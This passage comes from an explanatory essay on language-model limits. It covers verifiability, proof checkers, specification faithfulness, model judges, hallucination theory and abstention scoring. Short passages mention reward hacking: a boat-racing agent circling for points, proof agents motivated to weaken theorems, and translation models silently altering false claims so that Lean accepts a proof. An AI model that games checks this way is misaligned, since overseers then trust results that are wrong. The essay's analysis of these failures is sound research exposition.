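Here p(o) is the probability the agent gave to outcome o, and r(o) is 1 for the correct outcome and 0 for any other. The sum includes the correct outcome even if the agent did not list it. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. The score therefore rewards calibration as well as accuracy.

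The agents did learn something from the news. GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% accuracy with daily updates, compared with 17.9% when no new articles arrived. But it reached 31.2% when it started fresh on each question one day before the answer came out, so daily updating achieved only about half of the possible gain. The fresh attempts had a small advantage because the researchers asked the model to concentrate on one question at a time.

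Another experiment suggests that old forecasts were part of the problem. Goel and colleagues started several agents from the initial forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Three of the agents had similar gains over the period, but every agent still finished with a score below zero, worse than if it had made no forecasts, even though it could see that its forecasts were doing badly. The researchers also saw agents treat their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

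These results are often poor, but they do not show that fixed weights are the cause. GPT-5.5 had the same weights when it scored 24.8% and when it scored 31.2%. The difference came from the information in its context and how it used its earlier work, and developers may be able to improve both without a new design. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus improved over time only when the researchers gave them better scaffolding, which consisted of forecasting guidelines and a more organised memory. All three models in a separate test did worse without any memory. To show that fixed weights are the obstacle, researchers would need to compare these models with one that keeps training as the news arrives, which Goel and colleagues propose as future work.

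### Whether models can produce new ideas

Cao also concludes from the fixed weights that a trained language model can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce truly new ideas by itself. People, by contrast, keep revising their concepts, and he thinks this may be how they arrived at ideas such as number and entropy.

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the simplest version of this claim, because they include proofs that experts had failed to find for decades, which a model could not have copied from its training data. A model with fixed weights can still reach statements that nobody has written before, much as the fixed rules of chess allow games that nobody has played. This is possible because everything the model writes while thinking becomes part of its input for the next step. Many of the proofs were checked by a symbolic program, as supporters of symbolic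 methods can fairly point out, but that program only accepts or rejects proofs and does not come up with them.

A narrower version of the claim has not been refuted. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that models trained on human concepts can't form new ones from raw data, a limit it calls an "abstraction barrier". An AI proof of an old conjecture doesn't rule this out, because people posed the conjecture and the proof may use only existing concepts. Better evidence against the barrier would be mathematicians or scientists adopting a new concept from an AI system, but it could take years to see whether they do.

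The alternatives have not passed this test either. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, says it asked its hybrid system for a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet, and the system proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades.

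## The view that techniques work where answers can be checked

The two people who looked at Claude's butterfly-wing lattice struggled to tell whether it was any good, because they had no quick way to test the sheet's strength. By contrast, a program can check a proof line by line. Some researchers think this difference largely determines which weaknesses developers can fix. In their view, current techniques work well where some signal easily and reliably separates success from failure, and poorly elsewhere.

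The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known version of this view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Checking a sudoku takes far less time than solving it, whereas a new diet takes moments to propose but years to test. Wei argues that training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as marked pass or fail. Under these conditions, a neural network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests.

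Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that a task's verifiability best predicts whether AI can learn it, because it determines how much a system can practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises a later version of the argument, which uses verifiability to explain how models can excel at code and mathematics yet fail the car-wash question.

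Other supporters care more about checking finished work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The company Harmonic built its Aristotle system on this principle, and some planning systems also use external checkers. Symbols play a smaller role here than in Yuan Cao's approach, since the symbolic program only checks the work.

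### The arithmetic of generating and checking

The basic method is to generate many candidate answers, check each one, and keep those that pass. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model by rewarding answers that pass. At run time, a system submits an answer that passed.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries. If the tries are independent and the check is perfect, the chance of at least one success in 60 tries is

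1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Checking answers can turn an unreliable model into a fairly reliable system, but less so if the check lets some wrong answers through. Suppose a model is right in 5% of its tries, and the check passes every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, 50 are right and 950 are wrong, and 19 of the wrong ones pass. So 19 of the 69 accepted answers, or 28%, are wrong.

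Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. If p is the chance that a try is right and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, a try gets accepted with probability s = p + f(1 − p). A system that picks at random among the accepted answers then succeeds after N tries with probability

S = (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More tries push the chance that at least one answer passes the check towards 100%, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right.

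| Success rate per try | 60 tries, perfect check | 60 tries, 2% of wrong answers pass | Unlimited tries, 2% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 71% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 16% | 20% |

A check that sometimes passes wrong answers does little harm on easy problems, but it can make accepted answers unreliable on hard ones, where most of the model's answers are wrong. If only 5% of the model's answers are right, the check can pass no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers for 99% of accepted answers to be right.

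Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this effect in the models of that time. They ran a much fuller set of tests on programs that had passed a short set. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free, because the problems that need many tries are the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Iyengar has since confirmed that wrong programs from more capable models get past tests more often, so although these models make fewer mistakes, the tests have to improve along with them.

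Assuming that tries are independent also overstates how much repeated tries help. Iyengar reanalysed results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, which solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The model actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A check cannot select an answer that the model never produces, and at a success rate of one in a million, a 95% chance of success takes about three million tries. Larger models and better training can therefore still help, even when the check is perfect.

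### Machine-checked proofs

The best evidence for this view comes from proof checkers, which are as close to a perfect check as developers have. One example is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a model proved each of these correctly 99.9% of the time and nothing caught its errors, the chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a trillion. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this is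 evidence about accuracy over a very long task more than about discovery.

OpenAI's October release is evidence about discovery, but it fits the view less well. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises more Lean proofs as the company obtains them, but more than half of the results appeared without a complete one, which suggests that the model's proofs were often good before Lean checked them. Practice on checkable problems may have taught the model to write such proofs, as Wei would expect, but then the benefit came from training, not from filtering at run time. Some of the proofs had faults. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs within four days, though they consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

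### Proofs about software

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing cannot rule out crashes on untested inputs. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a joint project with the company Theorem that turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every possible input up to a set size. Claude proved these statements for 123 open-source libraries.

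According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proofs, and the project took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

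In an older project, experts took years to write the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, which shows how much time Claude can save. But that proof showed that the code does exactly what its specification says, while Claude's proofs rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, on a simplified model of the computer. Claude also failed to prove some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

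### Whether the check tests the right thing

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that, roughly, a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a largest value. In a faithful version, there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. Swapping the order gives a version in which, for every y, there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements.

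The error can also turn a false claim into a provable one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a translation model a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's Lean version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. All the specially trained translation models that Cornish and colleagues tested made such silent corrections, and the models that handled correct statements best made them most often.

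Checks are meant to catch wrong steps, but wrong steps are also the ones most often mistranslated into Lean. Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' written proofs, misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common reason was that a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, stopped the Lean version from compiling, and the software corrected the mistake to make it compile.

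Software has another gap, between a program and its formal description. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report a test in which Claude had to formally describe a program that keeps several computers in agreement. Its description passed every automatic check, but it was essentially copied from the research paper behind the method and had little to do with the code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the code. Bugs can also occur outside the proved part of a program. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs of one proved program turned up two such bugs, but no memory errors in the application code.

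These problems are manageable when the statement is short and people read it. The formal statement of OpenAI's weaker Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a trick. A specification for a large program is much harder to read, and someone still has to decide what the program should do.

### Rubrics and model judges

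Many useful tasks have no exact check, including some in software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns programs that break their own implicit rules without crashing, so automated tools rarely detect the bugs. More broadly, Transformer says that models trained with RLVR still struggle in open-ended situations, where it's unclear which action deserves a reward.

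Developers can try to extend the method with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade each answer. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give three points for saying when to see a doctor, two for the correct dose of medicine and one for clear language. An answer that meets the other two criteria scores four out of six whether it gives a wrong dose or says that the model doesn't know the dose. Developers can subtract points for a wrong dose, but the penalty works only if the grading model detects the error. A rubric therefore meets some of Wei's conditions, since it is quick and ranks answers, but it is weakest on the one that matters most for hallucination, a close link between the score and the truth.

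Model judges make mistakes even when a question has a definite answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If the judges had tossed coins, this would have happened to only about 14% of wrong answers. Adding judges can make things worse. If each judge accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of persuasive wrong ones, a majority of three independent judges accepts about 99% and 65%, so acceptance of wrong answers rises proportionally more. Iyengar found that real judges had this problem on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, the set of science questions. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller parts, which may help, but graders with the same blind spots will still miss the same errors.

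Optimising against a flawed check makes its flaws matter more. When a system generates many answers and submits the one a judge scores highest, its accuracy approaches the judge's accuracy on top-scoring answers. That can be much lower than the judge's average accuracy if polished falsehoods score best. A similar problem can arise in training. In OpenAI's early days, agents learning a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. An agent rewarded for completing proofs has a similar incentive to weaken the theorem it is meant to prove.

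### What the view predicts

The three views differ most clearly on how AI will perform on two tasks of similar difficulty when only one is easy to check. Amodei expects skills learned on the easily checked task to carry over substantially to the other. Critics of the design expect the same underlying faults in both. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at the task that is easy to check. He also implies that developers should be able to make quick progress on a neglected task by building a good check for it, without a much larger model or a new design.

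The car-wash question is also easy to check, so the contrast between it and difficult proofs supports Wei less than it seems to. Anyone can write an answer key for a thousand such questions, so a lack of verifiability alone cannot explain the failure. Developers may not have trained models on questions like these, or practice on other checkable tasks may not have carried over. Wei's law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". When AI fails to solve a checkable problem, a supporter can say that the problem is impossible or needs more time. OpenAI's model produced no result on most of the problems it tried, although mathematical proofs are among the easiest things to check.

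A fairer test would start with two tasks that a model does equally badly, build a reliable check for one, train the model on that task, and measure its performance on both. If only the trained task improved, the result would support Wei's view. If both improved, Amodei's explanation would be the better one, and if neither did, critics of the models' design would have a stronger case.

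## Whether false facts come from missing knowledge or failed recall

When a model gives the wrong birthday for a minor politician, it may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it during pretraining and failed to recall it. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these two errors, but they need different fixes. Larger models and more training text can supply missing facts, while thinking before answering and post-training (any training after pretraining) may help a model recall facts it has already learned. How much scaling can still improve factual accuracy therefore depends on how many errors are of each kind.

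### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

The statistical theory of Kalai and colleagues compares writing valid statements with judging whether statements are valid. Any language model can be used to judge validity, because it gives every text a probability, and a high probability can count as "valid". Kalai and colleagues show that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging validity, so a model that is bad at judging must also write falsehoods.

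Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. The training text contains no errors. A test then mixes two kinds of text in equal parts: valid texts from the same source as the training text, and errors picked at random from E. The model labels a text valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Call the share of wrong labels err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid", and call the share of errors in the model's own writing err. Theorem 1 states that

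err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

In words, the rate at which a pretrained model writes errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies texts as valid or erroneous, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The second, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model's texts fall above the threshold and how often real texts do.

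The proof handles the two ways to mislabel a text separately. Each error in E appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model accepts an error as valid, it also generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's probability in the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose a share b of real text falls below the threshold. The model wrongly rejects all of it, and these mistakes make up b/2 of the test. A calibrated model writes texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur, so they make up at least b − δ of its output. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to that share, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, and adding the two cases gives the theorem.

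Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense. Later training can move a model towards this behaviour, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in finished products. Mohsin and colleagues, by contrast, claim that their impossibility proofs cover every model.

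### The birthday example

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has not seen from the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions would concern someone new. People who appear only once were nearly left out, so a large number of them means that many others probably were left out. The model can only guess among 365 dates for these missing people, so a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

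The full version holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%. With a million examples, it drops to about 8% because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every date it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to 20%, so for large collections of examples, calibration does not force an error rate much above the guaranteed minimum.

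These errors are about people absent from the training text. People who appear once matter here only because their number helps to estimate how many are absent. More parameters cannot help with absent facts, and more text helps less than one might expect, because it adds second mentions of some people and first mentions of others.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how many facts appeared only once. As the share of these single-appearance facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Calibration also worsened, which is why the share of false statements could stay below the share of single-appearance facts.

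They also fine-tuned small, older language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in one of them, T5-Small. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so the model wrote fewer doubtful ones, but the repetition taught it nothing new. Repetition at the same stage made hallucination worse in two GPT-2 models.

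### Errors the singleton rate does not explain

The singleton rate sets only a minimum for the error rate, so other causes can still produce errors when the singleton rate is near zero, as with the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues also discuss trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from only the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only the words "out of" as input, so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half of the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

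Invented references are harder to explain by missing knowledge. Authors' websites, CVs and other papers usually mention a publication many times, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. On this account, the training text contained the facts, but the model either failed to store them or could not retrieve them.

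### What larger models add

A larger model can store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports the same pattern for 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, though size accounted for less of the variation (79%).

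Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but Li found no clear improvement over time in factual knowledge among models of the same size. He argues that a reasoning skill is a general procedure, which a better-trained model can store more compactly, whereas an arbitrary fact has to be stored as it is. Specifying a founding year among 500 possible years takes about 9 bits. Estimates of network capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the year alone takes up roughly two to five parameters.

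The fit is probably a little too good because Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This was meant to remove ambiguous questions, but it also removed some evidence against the pattern. A more important limitation is that we can't tell from accuracy whether larger models store more facts or retrieve them better.

### Telling missing facts from lost ones

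In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each fact. Each model attempted every task eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced more than 4 million graded responses.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had stored this, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name and asked it to continue. In a second task, they added a question after the same passage. They counted the fact as *encoded* if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one of these tasks. They switched thinking off so that the model could not work out the answer.

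To test whether the model *knew* the fact, the researchers asked it four questions without the passage. The answer to two was the bassist and the answer to the other two was the band, and the wordings differed. The model counted as knowing the fact if it was right more than half the time on all four. If it had encoded the fact but did not know it, even with thinking, the researchers counted this as a recall failure.

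| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

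Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall. It recovered less than 20% of the facts the models had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall what it has encoded.

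Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves encoding but not necessarily recall. In the Gemma 3 family, scaling from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could then fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%. Scaling therefore seems to have improved both encoding and recall in this family, although recall remained much weaker than encoding.

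Newer models are sometimes worse at direct recall. GPT-4.1 recalled 65.7% of the facts directly, GPT-5 recalled fewer, and GPT-5.2 recalled fewer still.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini 3 Pro's failures on obscure facts came more often from failed recall than from missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. The model had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking helped more with rare facts, adding 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for popular ones.

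Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund et al. (2024) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked what B is. They called this the reversal curse, and many researchers took it to mean that models learn a fact in only one direction. The effect has shrunk but not disappeared. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed the order. When GPT-5 used thinking, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

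When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. They infer that models associate the two names in both directions but have trouble recalling the association in one direction. However, the list of answers may let a model avoid the reversed question. A model that cannot get from Bobby Paterson to his band may still recognize "Love and Money" on the list and recall who played bass in it, which uses the fact in its original direction. The result shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored a link both ways.

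### How thinking helps a model remember

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. One is that it gives the model extra computation. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy on a corrected set of SimpleQA questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and over many attempts real thinking did better.

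The other reason is that related facts can lead the model to the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered directly. When it could think first, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking switched off when the researchers gave it the facts it had listed, minus the statement that revealed the answer.

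This process can go wrong if the model invents one of the related facts. When all the facts in its thinking were correct, 41.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The gap is partly because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose facts had passed a web search check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, although a system that can search the web to check its thinking could also search for the answer.

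Whether thinking helps also seems to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues merely told the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the larger ones were more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in eight tries but less likely to do so consistently.

### What post-training can recover

Developers can also use factual questions for reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers without letting them think first. They then tested the models on different facts, so that memorizing the training answers would not help. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%, and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B from 35% to 50%.

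The training mostly increased the likelihood of answers that the models already gave occasionally. Before training, the models could usually produce the same answers in 256 tries. Of the questions a model first got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those where at least half of 128 sampled answers had been right, but only 6% to 13% of those where none had been right. On SimpleQA, the three main models started at about 4% to 5% and did not meaningfully improve.

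Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a similar limit in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, where they trained a model to think about trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA. Under a stricter measure that required the exact wording of an accepted answer, the trivia score rose by 27 points instead of 10, but much of that larger gain came from learning how to phrase an answer.

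Post-training can also make a model stop producing facts it produced before. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines such cases after supervised fine-tuning and reports that most involve the format or length of the answer, with few clear cases of a wrong name. Counting these format and length failures as lost knowledge overstates how much knowledge there is to recover.

### How far the Wikipedia result reaches

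Testing models on facts from Wikipedia makes it more likely that a study will find they have stored nearly everything. Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia in pretraining, and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the least-visited pages in the study cover subjects that someone considered worth an article, whereas a birthday that appears in a single obituary may not be in Wikipedia at all.

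Models score much lower on other questions. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 88% of the Wikipedia facts and GPT-5 about 84%. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues measured accuracies of 71% and 49% for the same models, even though their test required only one correct answer per question. At the most obscure level of Li's test, which includes computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a researcher's field and one real detail of their work. Neither SimpleQA nor Li's test measures how many of these facts the models had encoded.

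The definitions also create part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to have encoded a fact, but all four to know it. If the tasks were equally hard and a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each, it would appear to encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. These figures are similar to the real ones. Still, the definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 missed 17% of encoded facts on the two direct questions alone. The main findings also held when the researchers changed the required share of correct answers, even to 99%.

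The researchers judged whether a fact was "encoded" by the model's behavior, without looking inside the model for it. A hundred words of context might help a model guess a name it never learned, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a stricter probe, which gives away much less than a whole passage. It supplies only the first token of the answer and compares the result with what happens after a wrong first token.

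### How many errors each technique could fix

The figures of Calderon and colleagues allow a rough division of the facts that a model did not know without thinking.

| Model | Thinking recovers | Encoded, but not recalled even with thinking | Missing, even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14% | 50% | 36% |

For facts like these, thinking could fix more than half of the direct errors of the two strongest models. The net benefit is slightly smaller, because thinking also makes models get some facts wrong that they otherwise get right. Post-training could fix at most about another third. In experiments on weaker models, reinforcement learning recovered few answers that the models never gave on their own. Scaling would mainly help with the last column, which is only 6% to 10% for the strongest models but more than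 a third for Gemma 3 27B. It may also improve recall, as it did within the Gemma family.

For more obscure facts, the missing share is probably much larger, though nobody has measured it in the same way. Scaling can still help with facts that appear in the training text but did not fit into a smaller model. If an arbitrary fact appears nowhere in that text, a larger model, longer thinking and better recall do not help. The model then needs a document that contains the fact, or it has to decline to answer.

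## Whether models can be trained to say they do not know

Declining to answer requires no new knowledge of the world, but the model has to judge how likely its answer is to be right, and it needs an incentive to decline when that chance is low. Pretraining tends to make a model fairly well calibrated, which gives it some basis for this judgement, but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward guessing.

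### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks score a blank the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, an unhelpful answer earns three or four points and a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations earns five or six, so "I don't know" can still score lower than an invented answer.

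A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L).

This threshold, t, is 3/4 when L is 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. One that is 70% likely to be right scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so leaving the question blank is better. If L is 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

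An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a correct answer scores 1, a blank 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the same scores as under the penalty rule.

The choice of penalty can determine which version of a model a developer releases. For example, a model might face 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 30.

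| What the model answers | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | **60** | 20 | −60 |
| Questions with a 60% or 90% chance | 54 | 16 | 30 | 54 | **38** | 6 |
| Questions with a 90% chance | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 32 | **24** |

All three versions have learned the same facts, but a developer who picks the one with the highest accuracy (L = 0) gets 40 false answers.

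### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and say it does not know when the penalty is high.

They compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. Without a stated scoring rule, the more cautious GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

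The same figures give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to leave blank. The instruction made it answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about six of them right, a success rate of roughly 9%. Its success rate was 43% on the questions it had answered by choice, so it could evidently tell, to a useful degree, which questions it was likely to get wrong.

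The main experiment tested whether scoring discourages developers from adopting a remedy for hallucination. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Each cell in the table gives the result without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
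|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

At L = 1 the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. For every hundred questions, the check led to 19 fewer wrong answers and ten fewer right ones. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that trade, but a developer who advertises accuracy would see it drop from 71% to 61%.

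Stating the rule removed the conflict between accuracy and the penalized score, and the check then improved both. This is partly because the procedure changed. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers told the model never to abstain, so the check was used to pick the better of the two answers, which produced the small gains in accuracy.

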